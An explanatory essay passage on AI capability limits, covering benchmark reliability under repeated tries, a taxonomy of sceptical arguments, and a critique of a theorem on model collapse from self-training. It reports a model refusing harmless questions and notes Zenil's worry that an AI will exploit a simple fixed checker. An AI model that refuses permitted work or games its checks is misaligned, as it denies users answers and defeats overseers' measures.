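The word "reliably" also affects which impossibility proofs rule out a capability. On this account, a proof that no weights could do better than chance would rule one out, but a proof that every model errs on at least one input would not, because a reliable model can still make rare mistakes. How rare they must be is a matter of choice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls a task effectively impossible for a model if its probability of success is almost zero, and reliably solvable if that probability is above some higher threshold. Many tasks fall between the two, and calling them simply "possible" or "impossible" hides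 this.

### Right once and right every time

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, show how much the standard of reliability can change a verdict. Their test has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, consisting of an original and three variants with, for example, different names or a different layout. Eighteen models answered each question six times without tools, and Kelly and colleagues used the answers to estimate scores by several standards. The best five models had these results:

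| Standard of success | Score |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96–98% |
| Right at least once in four tries at the same question | 97–98% |
| Right at least once in 16 tries, four at each question in a family | 100% |
| Right on all 16 tries | 80.5–92.4%, with an average of 85.8% |

Small differences in single-try success rates become large when every try has to succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 tries had to succeed.

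If mistakes were random, a model that was right on 97 percent of tries would get all 16 tries right only about 61 percent of the time. The best models did much better than that because their mistakes tended to fall on the same questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that a lack of capability is rarely the reason leading models fail these tasks. They cite the perfect scores for 16 tries and the finding that a model that fails one question is only slightly more likely to fail its variants. But the scoring is very lenient, because a model gets credit for a whole family if it answers any one of the four questions correctly once. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, usually repeatedly, while the other three questions caused few problems. It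 is doubtful that those models can do that task, even though they can do most tasks of that kind.

The amount of reasoning a model may do also matters, but much more for mathematical and rule-following tasks than for vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning allowed for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for getting all 16 tries right fell by 42 points on the former and 3 points on the latter. Mistakes in seeing, such as miscounting objects, caused 73 percent of all wrong answers.

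Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so these figures are not error rates for everyday questions. The figures also don't show that people are more consistent than models, because nobody tested people repeatedly. On a single attempt, people answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the best models' scores.

Refusals raise a problem for the conditional account. Philosophers have long objected to such accounts that it seems wrong to say a person in a coma can raise her arm just because she might raise it if she tried, since she cannot try. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6 percent of its tries. Kelly and colleagues count these refusals as failures, since a model should not refuse harmless questions. They give it a score of 63.0 percent for getting all 16 tries right. Counting every refusal as correct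 would have raised the score to 67.4 percent. That higher score may be closer to what the model could do if it never refused, but the lower one is more useful to someone who needs answers.

### Five kinds of sceptical argument

Many arguments about the limits of AI don't specify any definitions, which makes them hard to test. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy sorts them by the kind of limit they appear to claim:

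| Claimed limit | What it means | Example, as Guerzhoy interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No Turing machine can produce human-level language | Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems |
| Intractable | A computer could do it, but it would take far too long | Jerry Fodor's argument that thinking requires working out everything an action does and does not change |
| Unlearnable | A suitable program exists, but a language model cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | The argument by van Rooij and colleagues |
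| Too little capacity | A language model cannot represent what it would need | The "stochastic parrots" comparison with simple models that predict each word from a fixed number of earlier words |
| Category error | Producing human-level language is not a computation at all | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that text alone cannot teach meaning |

The distinction matters because different evidence bears on each kind. For example, weights set by hand could refute a claim about capacity but not one about learning. Guerzhoy thinks arguments of the last kind are hard to state formally, so a theorem about computation is unlikely to settle them.

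Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of these arguments are about learnability. Yann LeCun, for example, argues that human-level language requires a model of how the world works, and that language models have none. Guerzhoy treats this as a claim about learning, because large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms.

This finding depends partly on Guerzhoy's method. When someone claims that language models lack a mechanism, Guerzhoy by default classifies the claim as one about learning. The theorems that justify this default allow the network to be as large as necessary. For a network of fixed size that answers in one pass, Merrill and Sabharwal's results suggest that the obstacle can be capacity rather than learning. The classification therefore depends on which systems the sceptic had in mind, which is often unclear in informal arguments.

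### How to test a result

The following procedure helps to find out how far an impossibility result depends on its definitions:

1. **List the assumptions.** These include the systems, the task, the standard of success and the resources, together with any unproved conjectures.
2. **Find where the proof uses each one.** If no step needs an assumption, the result also holds without it.
3. **Change one assumption at a time.** If a step then fails, this proof no longer works, but another proof might. Showing that the limit has gone takes an example of a system that succeeds.
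4. **Look for a simulation or a reduction** that connects the theorem to the system or task of interest. Check its direction and its cost.
5. **Put in realistic sizes.** A limit that holds eventually may matter at once or only at sizes nobody will reach.

### A worked example: models that train on their own output

*On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026) presents a theorem about models that learn from text they have generated. Web Directions describes a blog post that summarised it under the title "AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!"

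**The assumptions.** Let P be the distribution of real data, and let Qₜ be the distribution of outputs from generation *t* of the model. The next generation trains on the mixture

αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

where αₜ is the share of training data that comes from outside. Training tries to match this mixture as closely as possible, using a finite sample. Zenil counts a signal as coming from outside if its correctness does not depend on the model. Besides fresh human text, this includes the results of experiments and outputs that an external program has checked. The theorem assumes that αₜ dwindles to zero, and it measures success by how closely the model matches P.

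Zenil describes two kinds of collapse. The first is a loss of variety, which Zenil proves for a model that receives no outside data. A sentence with a probability of one in a million has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of a million sentences. If it is absent, and the next model gives no probability to anything outside the sample, neither that model nor its successors will ever produce the sentence. This step requires a finite sample, a model that gives unseen sentences no probability, and no outside data that could bring the sentence back.

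The second kind of collapse is drift. Take some average property of the text, such as sentence length, and let *e*ₜ be the gap between the model's average and the true one. Zenil's equation for the average then becomes

*e*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ)*e*ₜ + random error.

Outside data shrinks the gap by the fraction αₜ in each generation. As αₜ approaches zero, this correction disappears and the random errors accumulate.

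If the share of outside data, αₜ, stays at 1 percent, the typical gap levels off at about seven times the error of a single generation. With no outside data, it reaches 100 times that error after 10,000 generations and keeps growing. A small but steady supply of outside data is therefore enough to stop the unlimited drift. Zenil similarly proves that an idealised model with such a supply converges to P.

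**Changing the sample size.** The drift also depends on the assumption that the random error stays the same size in every generation. If each generation trained on twice as many examples as the one before, the variance of the error would halve each time, and the total variance would stay below twice that of the first generation, even with no outside data. The sample size could not keep doubling for long in practice, but the example shows that a lack of outside data alone does not cause unlimited drift.

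**Changing the standard of success.** Researchers disagree about what counts as *model collapse*, the usual name for this kind of decline. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that at least eight definitions are in use, and *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that the same results can count as collapse under one researcher's definition but not another's.

For example, suppose a model's variety rises or falls by half in each generation, with equal chances. The average over many separate runs never changes, but a run with 50 rises and 50 falls ends with less than a millionth of its original variety. There is no collapse if collapse is defined by the average, even though most runs lose almost all their variety. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging the single run, because developers of large language models can't afford to repeat the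 whole process many times.

Matching P is also an odd standard for self-*improvement*. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became extremely good at Go by playing against itself, and it would have played worse if it had been trained to play like people.

Zenil adds that a model cannot gain information about P by training on its own output. That is correct, but a model can improve without gaining such information. Someone who knows the rules of multiplication has all the information needed to find any product but still has to calculate it. A model could work out many products in writing, train on the answers and then give them faster.

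Zenil applies the theorem to predictions of a technological singularity, a point at which AI rapidly improves itself. Zenil argues that such predictions assume less and less outside help, so αₜ must approach zero. But an AI system could work without people and still receive outside signals. It could run its own experiments or test its proofs with a proof checker, and Zenil's definition counts the results as outside signals. The theorem therefore does not cover such a system.

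Zenil accepts this limit in general, writing that the results "do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse". But he argues that open-ended subjects have no perfect checker. He says that a checker that is itself a trained model will collapse too, and that if the checker follows simple fixed rules, the AI will learn to exploit them. These are serious practical concerns, but Zenil doesn't prove that a system with an imperfect checker behaves like one with no checker. A checker can be independent of the model and still make mistakes, and a model that exploits those mistakes may get worse for a different reason from the one in the theorem.

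Training entirely on generated data doesn't always lead to collapse either. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies groups of models that learn from one another. A model trained only on another model's output can avoid collapse if the other model learns from stable sources.

For a realistic example, suppose a word makes up 1 percent of the text and each generation trains on a million independently drawn words. Random error typically changes the word's share by about 0.01 percentage points in one generation and about 0.03 points over ten. Without any outside data, the typical drift would take roughly 10,000 generations to reach a full percentage point. But a word as rare as the one-in-a-million sentence above may be missing from the first sample. This fits the earlier experiments that Zenil describes, in which models lost the rarest parts of their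 original data first.
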